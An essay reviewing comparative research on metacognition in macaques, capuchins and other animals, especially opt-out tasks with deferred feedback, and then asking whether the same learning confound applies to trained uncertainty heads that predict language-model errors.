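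Hampton's remedy for hesitation is the same early opt-out that controls for response competition. In a memory task, the monkey sees a picture, waits, and then decides whether to take the test before seeing the possible answers, so it can't yet hesitate between them. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with six macaques. Some of its tasks favored working memory, which the monkey has to keep active during the delay, and others favored familiarity, which arises when the monkey sees the picture again. The monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test, and most accurately at the test in the familiarity task.

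The judgments during the delay are better evidence against the hesitation explanation. At the test, the monkey sees the picture again, so the advantage there could come from a sense of familiarity or from hesitation over the picture.

This remedy is harder to apply to the sparse-dense task because the box itself is the test. An experimenter could show the box, remove it, offer the opt-out alone, and only then display the two answers in unpredictable positions. The monkey could still waver between "sparse" and "dense", though not between two places on the screen.

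The response-competition account also predicts that a more attractive food should strengthen an animal's urge to answer at once. Researchers have tested this by hiding food in one of several opaque tubes and letting the animal look inside before it chooses. Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques did not look less when the food was better.

*Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (Basile, Schroeder and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest test of these alternatives. This is the memory experiment, printed in 2015, that Smith and colleagues cite against response competition. Macaques could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The hypotheses included learned responses to the animal's own behavior, competition between responses, and a general habit of searching until the answer turns up. Only the hypothesis that the monkeys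 monitored their memory received consistent support. They asked to see the answer again when their memory was poor.

This evidence doesn't depend on when or in what order feedback arrives. It is the best reason to doubt that hesitation or weak inclinations explain macaques' opt-outs in general, but it doesn't rule out either explanation for the density task, because a monkey could monitor its memory in one experiment and follow its hesitation in another.

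### Which signal the animal discriminates

Psychologists call a light a discriminative stimulus when it signals to a rat that pressing a lever will bring food. Basile and Hampton propose to study metacognition as a discrimination of this kind, in which the stimulus may be inside the animal. Hampton had argued in 2009 that a private assessment of memory might control behavior by the same rules as a light.

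We can't predict the effect of deferred feedback from this approach without specifying the signal that controls the opt-out. A monkey that relies on density should skip the wrong trials when it moves to a new range or task, whereas one that relies on a private signal of difficulty should keep skipping the hard ones. Deferring feedback lets the experimenter test how well the old signal works in a new setting before the monkey has had much chance to learn a new one.

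Researchers can identify the signal with a method from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, by varying one candidate while holding the others constant. *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Brown, Basile and colleagues, 2019) did this by comparing two kinds of memory judgment, keeping the availability of one memory signal the same and manipulating another. *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys* (Brown, Templer and Hampton, 2016) used generalization tests to find out whether public or private cues controlled the monkeys' judgments. Brown's master's thesis on the same question, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (2015), calls the evidence for a general private cue such as uncertainty "provisional". Hampton later wrote that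 monkeys generalize metacognitive skills "at least weakly" from one domain to another.

This conclusion is more modest than the one Couchman and colleagues drew from their transfer experiment with deferred feedback, and it comes from a laboratory sympathetic to the idea of private signals.

Smith and colleagues object to calling every internal state a stimulus. If an animal reported being unsure whether a philosophical proof was circular, they say, nobody would call the report stimulus control. They think the level of the judgment matters, and that being unsure whether two boxes match, or whether a dim memory is reliable, is very different from reacting to an unpleasant box. They are right that the word "stimulus" can hide such differences. But Basile and Hampton can accept the differences and still ask which signal the animal used, and Smith and colleagues' argument does not establish this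 for the density task.

Better measures of confidence don't establish metacognition either. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys* reports on four macaques that showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a possible reward. The study measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well an animal's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the animal performs the task. A score of zero means that confidence carries no information about accuracy, and all four monkeys scored above zero in both a perceptual task and a memory task. Their confidence was therefore informative, but a monkey could score above zero by using any signal that predicts errors.

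### Risk without self-monitoring

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, agree that associative learning does not explain the primate data well. They accept that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions, but deny that these decisions are metacognitive. A process can control another without being about it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody considers it a form of metacognition. In their view, metacognition has to represent the animal's own cognition in some way. The animal does not need the concept of a mental state to do this, just as someone can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognizing it as a bear.

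Carruthers and Williams suggest that the monkey imagines each available action and reacts emotionally to its likely outcome. When a box is hard to classify, answering either "sparse" or "dense" brings to mind a long, boring timeout, while opting out brings to mind the next trial. The monkey picks the option that feels least bad. They call its forecast first-order because it is about what will happen in the world, whereas a thought such as "I am unsure about this box" would be higher-order.

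The prediction under deferred feedback depends on how the monkey forecasts outcomes. If he forecasts the outcome of "dense" at Bin 13 from that answer's past outcomes there, he should opt out most where his answers have had the worst outcomes. The 2006 macaque did not, so his results count against this version, provided that he had stored those outcomes accurately. Alternatively, the monkey may know only that errors bring timeouts and expect an error whenever neither answer seems right. He would then opt out around his own breakpoint, as the 2006 macaque did. But his forecast would depend on his indecision, and his opt-outs alone cannot settle the remaining disagreement about whether he represents that indecision or is merely affected by it.

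Englund and Beran describe an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues (2014) that seems at first to favor the risk account. Macaques earned a token for each correct density judgment and had to "cash out" to exchange their tokens for food. If they made an error before cashing out, they lost all their tokens. The more tokens they had at stake, the wider the range of boxes on which they cashed out instead of answering.

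A monkey with *n* tokens that thinks only about the current trial should answer if its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p*(*n* + 1) > *n*

With one token banked, the monkey should answer when its chance of being right, *p*, is above 50%, and with four tokens, when *p* is above 80%. The stakes determine how high *p* must be, but the monkey could estimate *p* from a record of past outcomes, a forecast of risk or a feeling of confidence. Englund and Beran take the result as evidence that the monkeys monitored their confidence, but Carruthers and Williams could equally take it as evidence that they were sensitive to risk.

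The human results give limited support for inferring metacognition. People who take these tests produce similar curves and say they opted out because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are practiced at interpreting behavior, including their own, and often misidentify what caused it. A person's uncertainty could lead her to opt out without her awareness of it playing any part.

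Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), applies the same reasoning to memory. A monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if this picture was on the screen", where "this picture" is the image it remembers. If no image comes to mind, it declines the test. A monkey following this rule is thinking about what was on the screen, not about its memory. So even a monkey that asks to see the answer when its memory is poor, as in the experiment by Basile and colleagues, need not represent itself as having forgotten.

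Evidence from the brain has a similar problem. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which impairing a monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control, separated its memory or perception from its judgments about them. This supports the view that judging a memory involves more than having it. But forecasting risk is also an extra step, and the same impairment could disrupt it. Carruthers similarly argues that a second task disrupts macaques' opt-outs because imagining the outcomes of several actions takes working memory.

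### What the capuchins add

The capuchins neglected the opt-out but used the "middle" response easily, and Smith and colleagues took this as strong evidence that opting out is not associative. They argued that animals that could find the most rewarding response in one task should have found it in the other. The experimenters alternated the two tasks and balanced their order, so each capuchin served as its own control.

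That doesn't follow, because the payoffs were different. Let food be worth 1, and suppose that a capuchin dislikes a timeout only half as much as it likes food. On a box it can't classify, it has an even chance of being right, so guessing is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The expected value of guessing is higher than the opt-out's 0, so a pure cue learner would guess every time. The same animal would readily learn to respond "middle", which earned food.

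A later experiment by Beran, Perdue and colleagues (2016) fits this explanation. The capuchins had to choose among six items instead of two, which made guessing much worse, and they began to opt out adaptively. With one chance in six, a guess is worth

(1/6) × 1 − (5/6) × 0.5 = −0.25

and opting out is better. In general, an animal that values food at 1 should opt out of a two-choice guess only if a timeout costs it more than 1, but of a six-choice guess if a timeout costs it more than 0.2.

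Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins may simply be less sensitive to risk than macaques, and Carruthers and Williams regard the six-choice result as confirmation. The suggestion came before the experiment, which counts in its favor. But the 90-second timeout makes it harder to accept, because a capuchin could earn up to 30 pellets in that time. One that values the loss at less than a single pellet must care remarkably little about lost time. Alternatively, capuchins may have a weak ability to monitor uncertainty and use it only when guessing is very unlikely to succeed. The six-choice result undermines the simple contrast between macaques that monitor themselves and capuchins that can't, but it doesn't decide between these two explanations.

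One capuchin in the earlier study did start to opt out after the timeout became longer. Smith and colleagues suspect that he had come to treat the opt-out as another "middle" response after switching between the tasks so often. If so, he is the kind of animal critics had in mind, one whose opt-outs look like uncertainty monitoring but come from a habit learned for food.

Smith and colleagues made a similar argument about pigeons, which learn associations easily but had repeatedly failed opt-out tests even when opting out earned food. Later results have made this contrast less clear. Beran reports that Castro and Wasserman (2012) found that pigeons learned to use a response that made hard discriminations easier, and transferred it to other discriminations. In an experiment by Adams and Santi (2011), pigeons remembered better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

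### Procedural metacognition

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) gives an account that fits deferred feedback well and does not treat metacognition and reinforcement as rivals. She argues that animals have procedural metacognition, the kind that needs no concept of a mental state. The animal relies on features of its own processing, such as how quickly an answer comes, how long the whole decision takes and how many alternatives come to mind. The ease of this processing, which psychologists call fluency, produces feelings of confidence or doubt that guide the decision to answer or opt out.

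On this account, an animal gets feedback from the environment, in the form of food and timeouts, and from an internal signal produced by its own activity. The brain compares its current confidence with a running average of its past confidence and how those occasions turned out. If a decision goes less smoothly than usual, the animal feels doubt before any outcome arrives. The animal has learned from past successes and failures which features of processing to trust, so reinforcement is part of the account from the start.

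Under deferred feedback, such an animal should keep opting out where its decisions are slow or unstable. It would have trouble correcting a misplaced breakpoint, because a quick, stable decision feels right even when the answer is wrong. The 2006 macaque's results match both predictions, though a simple response-strength model can also produce a peak in opting out in the wrong place.

Whether an animal counts as metacognitive also depends on the definition. Hampton lists response time among the behavioral cues an animal could use without introspection, since an observer with a stopwatch can measure it. For Proust, the time a decision takes is one of the main cues that procedural metacognition uses. A monkey that opts out because an answer is slow to come might therefore be metacognitive by Proust's definition but not by Hampton's.

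Carruthers and Williams would say that this monkey controls its thinking without representing it. But they allow that metacognition could consist of monitoring a cognitive process in a perception-like way, without concepts. A feeling that rises and falls with the speed of a decision might qualify, if it is about the decision rather than only making one of the actions seem unattractive. No opt-out experiment with animals has directly tested which is the case.

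A study with human participants comes closer. In 2014 Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty thinking about mental states would still opt out sensibly but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Nicholson and colleagues (2019), a group that included Carruthers and Williams, tested autistic and non-autistic adults on an uncertainty task modeled on the animal experiments and on a task that required explicit judgments of confidence. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the first task but worse on the second. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and the ability to read other people's mental states was related only to performance on the explicit task.

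Carruthers and Williams conclude that the animal-style task does not measure metacognition. The group difference is good evidence for this because Carruthers had predicted it. The lack of correlation between the tasks is weaker evidence, since noise in either task lowers the observed correlation. If each task had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.12.

Proust's distinction between procedural and conceptual metacognition predicts the same pattern. Experiments with children give some reason to believe that the two are separate abilities, a possibility that Carruthers and Williams acknowledge but see little reason to accept. Paulus and colleagues (2013) taught children of about three and a half to associate animals with objects, then tested them and showed them a scale of five smiling faces for rating their confidence. The children did not explicitly rate their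 confidence higher for pairs they remembered, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had answered correctly. Bernard and colleagues (2014) found that three-year-olds skipped hard visual trials adaptively, and that this was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs.

These results show that some signal of accuracy guides children before they can report it, but not whether that signal is a simple form of metacognition or a first-order forecast.

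Carruthers and Williams also argue from evolution. People develop metacognition late, and it is generally weakly accurate at best, which would be surprising if our ancestors had shared the ability with monkeys for millions of years and depended heavily on learning. But their evidence mostly concerns explicit judgments. If monkeys have only procedural metacognition, the slow development of explicit judgment in humans is only weak evidence against their having it.

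### A metacognitive illusion

People expect to remember words better when they are in large type, although type size does not affect how well they remember them. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys*, looked for a similar mistake in macaques. The monkeys took memory tests and bet on their answers. According to Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, the monkeys were more confident with high-contrast images than with low-contrast ones, even though contrast did not affect their accuracy.

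This result is evidence against two explanations. Monkeys would have bet the same on both kinds of image if they had learned from outcomes how much reward each kind brought, or if they had read the strength of their memory directly. Ferrigno and colleagues propose that monkeys, like people, judge their memory by indirect cues that are usually reliable but sometimes misleading.

Image contrast, however, is visible to anyone. The monkeys may have bet more because the images were easy to process (a private cue) or because bright, clear images had accompanied success in earlier training (a public cue). An advocate of the risk account could add that a clear image makes the test look safer. Subias and colleagues point out that people also use external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so a monkey's reliance on one doesn't by itself show that it lacks metacognition. If so, ruling out public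 cues, as many of these experiments are designed to do, may be too strict a test.

Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, did not find the effect. They trained 17 capuchins and five macaques on a memory task, and four of the capuchins failed to qualify for the main tests. Before each memory test, the monkey chose a high or low bet. A high bet brought four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second timeout for a wrong one, while a low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout. Beran and Friedlein made some images harder to process, first by shrinking them and later by using similar abstract shapes. The monkeys remembered these images less well but did not bet less on them.

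This is not a straightforward failure to replicate the illusion. In the 2017 experiment, the clearer images were no easier to remember, so betting more on them was a mistake. Here they were easier to remember, so a monkey that monitored its memory should have bet more on them with or without an illusion. Most of the monkeys preferred one bet throughout, and as a group they favored the high one. That may have been sensible, because at 50% accuracy the high bet brings an average of one more pellet and ten more seconds of timeout than the low bet. It is therefore the better choice for any monkey that values a second at less than a tenth of a pellet. The experiment provides little evidence about what monkeys know of their memory if they had so little reason to use that knowledge.

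### Whether the challenge was met

Englund and Beran write that associative learning "was the challenge" to early reports of uncertainty monitoring, "and that challenge was met". They consider it conclusively established that neither associative learning alone nor public information alone can explain animals' metacognitive responses. They cite the 2006 experiment and many others in support.

The whole body of evidence makes it reasonable to infer metacognition in macaques. Memory tests with the opt-out offered in advance, the comparison of seven hypotheses and the transfer experiments each rule out a different explanation, and a single simple associative account would have trouble explaining them all. The inference is too strong for the 2006 experiment alone, because the animals could still have learned from the easy boxes and from block totals.

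Englund and Beran are more careful about the next step. They discuss a definition of introspection by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, which has three conditions: the process targets current mental states, it represents them, and the animal can use it to control its ongoing behavior. They think nonhuman primates meet the first and third conditions, but they are agnostic about the second, which Carruthers and Williams consider essential. Their disagreement with Carruthers and Williams is therefore less about what the experiments have shown than about whether to call it metacognition.

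Much of the field has moved in this direction. Beran wrote in 2019 that the dispute over associative learning had mostly subsided and that researchers now argued about whether controlled decisions are metacognitive. Hampton thought in 2009 that public mechanisms might explain most or all of the evidence, but ten years later he wrote that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private states. Crystal was an exception. He first interpreted his rat experiments as metacognition, changed his mind after seeing that simpler models could reproduce the data, and still wanted researchers to test every new claim against such models.

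Subias and colleagues report a consensus about great apes and some macaques but consider the case of capuchins unclear. Beran and Friedlein describe the consensus more cautiously, saying that at least some species perform in ways that require executive functioning and cognitive control, "if not" metacognition in the full sense.

Deferred feedback has had little influence on these opinions. The only deferred-feedback experiments that Subias and colleagues cite in their review are those from 2006 and 2010, both of which Smith, Beran and their collaborators ran with macaques. Neither they nor Englund and Beran mention a replication by another laboratory or with another species. Edmunds and colleagues have repeated the procedure independently, but with students who were learning categories and could not opt out.

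## How uncertainty heads are trained and whether the confound carries over

Some engineers want language models to hold back answers that are probably wrong, as the macaques did with the opt-out. One way is to attach an uncertainty head, a small trained module that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates the chance that its answer is wrong. An application can then suppress or flag any answer with a high estimate. Builders train the head on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, so it is known to have learned from past outcomes, whereas researchers had to infer whether past outcomes had taught a monkey when to opt out.

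### Training a head on marked answers

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) describe a design that several later papers reuse. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, 3,300 prompts asking for biographies of fairly famous people. The model knew enough to write something but got a good deal wrong. A larger model, GPT-4o, split each biography into single claims and marked each as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. The marking cost about $100 and was about 90% accurate.

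The researchers then recorded what happened inside Mistral as it wrote each claim. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention heads, which are separate from the uncertainty head, set how much each new token draws on earlier ones. For every token, the uncertainty head receives the weight that each attention head gave to the few preceding tokens, and the log probabilities of the model's top candidates for that position. A small neural network combines these numbers, averages the result over the claim and outputs *u*, the estimated chance that the claim is false. In the paper's example, a model writes that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. The uncertainty head gives 0.91 to the Grammy claim, which the model made up, and 0.31 to the Golden Globe claim.

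Training adjusts the head until its estimates fit the marks. If *v* is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a supported one, the loss for one claim is the binary cross-entropy

*L* = −[*v* ln *u* + (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *u*)]

For a false claim, the loss reduces to −ln *u*, which is near 0 when the head's estimate *u* is near 1 and grows without limit as *u* approaches 0. Training adjusts the head's weights to lower the average loss over all the claims and leaves the language model unchanged.

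A single update is easier to follow in a simpler head. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

*u* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Take an invented head of this kind with two inputs, one from attention and one from token probabilities. For a certain claim the inputs are 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are 1 and 2, and the constant is −3. Then *z* is −1.4 and *u* is 0.198. The claim turns out to be false, so the loss is 1.62. The program corrects each weight by

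new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (*v* − *u*) × input

and treats the constant as a weight whose input is always 1. The weights become 1.048 and 2.040 and the constant becomes −2.920. For the same claim the head would now give 0.219, with a loss of 1.52. If the claim had been supported, the estimate would have fallen to 0.193 instead.

This resembles the rule by which the invented animal in the sparse-dense task updated its stored values. Both rules make corrections in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes, so both require the outcome of each item. After enough claims the corrections cancel out, and a flexible enough head then outputs the share of false claims among all those that produced the same inputs. Anything in the inputs that predicts errors will lower the loss, whether it reflects the model's own state or only the difficulty of the question.

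### How well heads work

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, applied the same design to individual reasoning steps. They trained heads with fewer than 10 million parameters on about 32,000 solutions to math problems. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, marked the steps for one version, and the model that had written the solutions marked its own steps for another. They call the second version self-supervised, but the marking model saw the correct final answer in both cases, so the marks still relied on outside knowledge.

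Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, ChainUQ, with cross-entropy to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's final answers were correct. It takes in hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next, and gives extra weight to the tokens that state the conclusion. A second stage adjusts the estimate according to how well the reasoning steps support that conclusion.

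The papers use two measures, PR-AUC and AUROC. PR-AUC summarizes, across flagging thresholds, what share of flagged items are wrong and what share of wrong items are flagged. Random flagging gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of items that are wrong. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error estimate than a random right one, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Test | Measure | Random | Best label-free score | Trained head |
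|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelmanov and colleagues, biographies | PR-AUC | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Shelmanov and colleagues, movies (no training on movies) | PR-AUC | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Ni and colleagues, average of eight datasets | PR-AUC | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Yu and colleagues, HotpotQA questions | AUROC | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

On the HotpotQA questions, Yu and colleagues also trained a version of Shelmanov and colleagues' head, which scored 0.745 against ChainUQ's 0.759. A design from 2023 scored 0.749, so the newer architecture adds little on this test. The large gap is between heads trained on correctness labels and scores computed without them.

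### Labels and timeouts

A correctness label for every claim is trial-by-trial feedback. Each label is attached to a specific claim, so training has no credit-assignment problem. *Gaokerena* (2026), which reuses Shelmanov and colleagues' head for Persian medical models, describes even finer feedback, with each token labeled 1 in a false claim, 0 in a supported one, and left unlabeled elsewhere. Researchers deferred and rearranged the macaques' feedback to withhold this kind of information. Because the heads are trained with it, their success can't show that they would work without it.

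Nobody claims that the confound carries over to uncertainty heads. The dispute about the macaques was over how they had learned, and the builders of a head publish how it was trained. They also test it on new answers without giving it any feedback, which is stricter than deferring feedback. But a trained head on new questions is like the 2006 macaque after he had practiced with immediate feedback on the easiest boxes, because it still has what it learned from earlier outcomes.

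The two cases also differ in what does the learning. The monkey both classified the boxes and decided when to skip them. When a head is attached to a language model, only the head learns from the marks, and it is a separate program that takes the model's activity as input. A doctor can predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram even though the heart doesn't monitor itself. In the same way, a head that predicts errors shows that the model's activity contains information about errors, but not that the model uses it.

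It is unclear what information the head picks up. It could be the difficulty of the question, which an observer could judge without looking inside the model, or something about the state of this model on this attempt, such as a failure to retrieve a fact.

Good scores are compatible with difficulty alone. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with 10% wrong answers, and half are hard, with 50% wrong. A head that registers only which kind of question it is dealing with gives every easy question 0.1 and every hard one 0.5. Five sixths of the wrong answers are to hard questions and about 64% of the right answers are to easy ones, so, counting ties as half, its AUROC is

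(0.833 × 0.643) + ½ × (0.833 × 0.357 + 0.167 × 0.643) ≈ 0.74

Trained heads scored close to that on HotpotQA. The shares in this example are invented, and the real heads may well have used more than difficulty, but we can't tell from the score whether they did.

### Why deferring the labels would not help

Suppose the builders of a head copied the macaque experiments. They could shuffle their claims into blocks of four and give the training program only the number of false claims in each block. *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (2023) treats learning from such counts as a standard problem, and the cross-entropy loss shows why a head could solve it. The loss can be rewritten as

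*L* = −ln(1 − *u*) − *v* × ln(*u*/(1 − *u*))

where the mark *v* appears only once, as a multiplier. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that every loss that depends on a binary label has this form. A substitute for *v* that is correct on average therefore gives a loss that is correct on average. The block-total estimate that an animal could use is a substitute of this kind, provided that the blocks are random.

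Take the claim for which the invented head gave about 0.2. Suppose that half of the claims with these inputs are false. With individual marks, the correction *v* − *u* is 0.8 for the false ones and −0.2 for the true ones, which averages 0.3. With blocks, each total also includes three other claims. If 30% of all claims are false, those three add 0.9 false claims on average, so the program subtracts 0.9 from each total. The totals average 1.4, so the substitute for *v* averages 0.5 and the correction again averages 0.3.

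The individual corrections are noisier, with variance rising from 0.25 to 0.88, so the head needs about 3.5 times as many claims to learn as much. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) derives a bound on this kind of noise that grows with group size. The program doesn't need to be given the 30% rate of false claims in advance, since *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) estimates the overall rate from a separate set of group totals. At the prices Shelmanov and colleagues paid, the additional claims would cost a few hundred dollars.

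A block with no false claims gives a substitute mark of −0.9, and when a mark is negative, the loss keeps falling as the head's estimate approaches 0. A large head that memorized its training blocks could therefore become extremely overconfident, so the builders would have to constrain it or use a great many blocks.

If they managed that, the new head would be nearly the same as the original. It would have the same inputs and approach the same function of them, so if the original tracked question difficulty, the new one would too. Deferring feedback had some value with macaques because nobody knew how they learned, and the simplest kind of conditioning fails when outcomes arrive late and out of order. The builders of a head choose its learning rule. If they chose one that failed on block totals, the failure would come from the rule and would not show which cues a working head relies on.

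### Whether internal activity is a private cue

An uncertainty head that uses attention weights or hidden states may still be relying on public cues. Onlookers can't see these internal states, but a private cue in Hampton's sense must also give the subject an advantage over onlookers. Whether internal activity does so depends on what the head extracts from it. For example, an electrode in a macaque's visual cortex might register the density of a box, but density would still be a public cue because onlookers can see the box too.

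A language model's activations must encode the question for the model to answer it. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) uses this to build a difficulty detector. It trains a linear head on activations from the question alone to output the probability that the problem is hard. The training method, including the cross-entropy loss, is the same as for an uncertainty head, but the labels are different.

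*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes (simple heads) to predict either how hard people find a competition math problem or how often the model itself would solve it, using activations from before the model began to answer. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. The activations therefore contain clear information about human difficulty, which is public, and a head trained to predict errors could easily rely on it.

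Part of that gap may be noise, because researchers have to estimate a model's success rate from a limited number of attempts, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation. But the same paper also found that when the model reasoned for longer, the difficulty predicted by the probe for the model's own success agreed less with human difficulty, so that probe was evidently not just measuring what people find hard.

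*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. The timing of this signal makes it harder to interpret. Four tokens can't contain much of a solution, so the probe must have relied mostly on the question or on the model's first reaction to it. The paper concludes that the hidden state encodes both the model's confidence and how easy the question is.

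Difficulty for one particular model is an intermediate case. A model may be bad at questions about minor rivers that people find easy. A head that has learned this has learned something specific to the model, but anyone with a record of the model's past answers could learn it too.

Shelmanov and colleagues' choice of inputs gives some protection against learning the topic. They found that hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject matter. Heads trained on hidden states alone began to overfit after one to three passes through the data and reached a PR-AUC of 0.58 on validation biographies, compared with 0.64 for heads that used attention and token probabilities. Attention to a few preceding tokens probably reveals less about the topic, but it may still reveal the kind of claim the model is making. van Dijk found that the useful attention signal was concentrated on factual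 tokens such as names and numbers. If exact numbers are wrong more often than occupations or nationalities, a head could score well by detecting that the model is writing a number. The high estimate for "20 Grammy Awards" could have come from the model's uncertainty or from the presence of a number, which any reader can see.

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained a head for another model, Gemma 2, on text that Mistral had written. Gemma processed this text as if it were generating it, and the head learned from Gemma's activity and the marks on Mistral's claims. The head still beat the label-free methods, so at least part of what a head learns does not depend on a model's state while it makes its own mistakes. But it did substantially worse than a head trained on Gemma's own text. It may have lost information about the state of the model that wrote the text, but Shelmanov and colleagues attribute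 the drop to differences between the two sets of text, which would also lower performance.

A head has an advantage over an outside observer if the model's activity predicts errors better than the question and the visible answer do. One way to test for this is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a signal remained in this comparison on a logic task.

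### Signals that need no correctness labels

Some measures of uncertainty involve no marks. The simplest use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose, and an answer counts as uncertain if those probabilities are low. This is close to the response-strength account of opting out, in which an animal skips a trial because it has no strong tendency toward any answer.

Other measures use disagreement among a model's answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same. The semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that split 6, 3 and 1 give 0.90, and ten that agree give 0. This disagreement resembles Natua's wavering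 between the paddles. It reveals something about the model's state, but anyone who can repeat the question can observe it.

These measures avoid the most direct form of the confound because they use no labels showing which answers were wrong. Information about correctness can still affect them indirectly. Ni and colleagues mention that developers now train reasoning models with rewards for correct final answers, and such training can change the probabilities that a label-free score relies on. Researchers may also use knowledge of errors when they design a measure. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* presents an unsupervised method based on the observation that certain attention heads give less weight to earlier tokens when a model writes something false, and making that observation required knowing which statements were false.

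Difficulty can also confound label-free measures. A hard question tends to lower a model's token probabilities and make its answers vary, so uncertainty measures based on either would rise with difficulty even if they contained nothing specific to the attempt. Liu, Liu and Ran found that token confidences were associated with correct final answers even when the analysis had no access to the question, but those confidences would be lower throughout a hard problem, so the association could still reflect difficulty.

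They can also fail in ways that a trained head might avoid. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, defined as the spread of a model's predictions, from confidence that an answer is correct, and compares signals from different points inside a very small model. On a math question, the model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, although its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view. The macaque of 2006 made an error like the one on the math question at Bin 13, where he consistently answered "dense" and so showed little disagreement between responses.

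Labels can correct for this, because a head can learn from them that certain patterns of activity go with confident errors. That may be why trained heads score so much higher than label-free measures. But a head can also learn from labels which topics and kinds of claim a model tends to get wrong, which would also raise its score without any information about the model's state.

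## Testing what an uncertainty head has learned

An uncertainty head can score well by tracking difficulty alone. To check for this, researchers train other predictors on the same correctness labels but give them different inputs, either the question alone or a different model's activity. Neither input includes the original model's state, so if one of these predictors does as well as the original head, the head's score is no evidence that it uses that state.

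### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, made the question-only comparison for two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a small neural network to use the model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins to predict whether the answer would be right. They then trained a similar network on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a question into a list of numbers. sBERT stores few facts, and the labels were the second network's only information about Llama, so it had to rely on the topic, the format and other features of the question.

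The smaller Llama model's AUROC scores were as follows. "New domains" means that the test questions came from subject areas absent from training.

| Questions | Question only | Hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no two-option questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
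| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, a predictor that sees only the question comes close to the head's score. Part of its success may come from faulty marking. The answer key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, although he was also a mathematician, so a predictor can do well by learning which topics have incomplete keys. On HotpotQA, Yu and colleagues' heads scored about 0.75, and Seo and colleagues' question-only predictor scored roughly 0.7. The two groups used different Llama versions, but a score in the 0.70s on these questions is still weak evidence of self-monitoring.

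A gap remained in every comparison, and Seo and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They report that the gap grows when the questions offer fewer shortcuts. It grew on ParaRel, but it shrank by more than half on Explain. The paper reports an increase from 8.5 to 11.2 points on Mintaka, but the first figure is 10.4 when calculated from its AUROC scores, so the gap hardly changed.

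The gap is also an imperfect estimate of self-awareness. sBERT may miss public features that a larger model picks up, such as how famous a person is, and the subtraction would then count the effect of fame as self-awareness. The gap can also be too low. If Llama knows little history, a question's topic is correlated with Llama's lack of knowledge, and the subtraction attributes all of their shared predictive power to the question.

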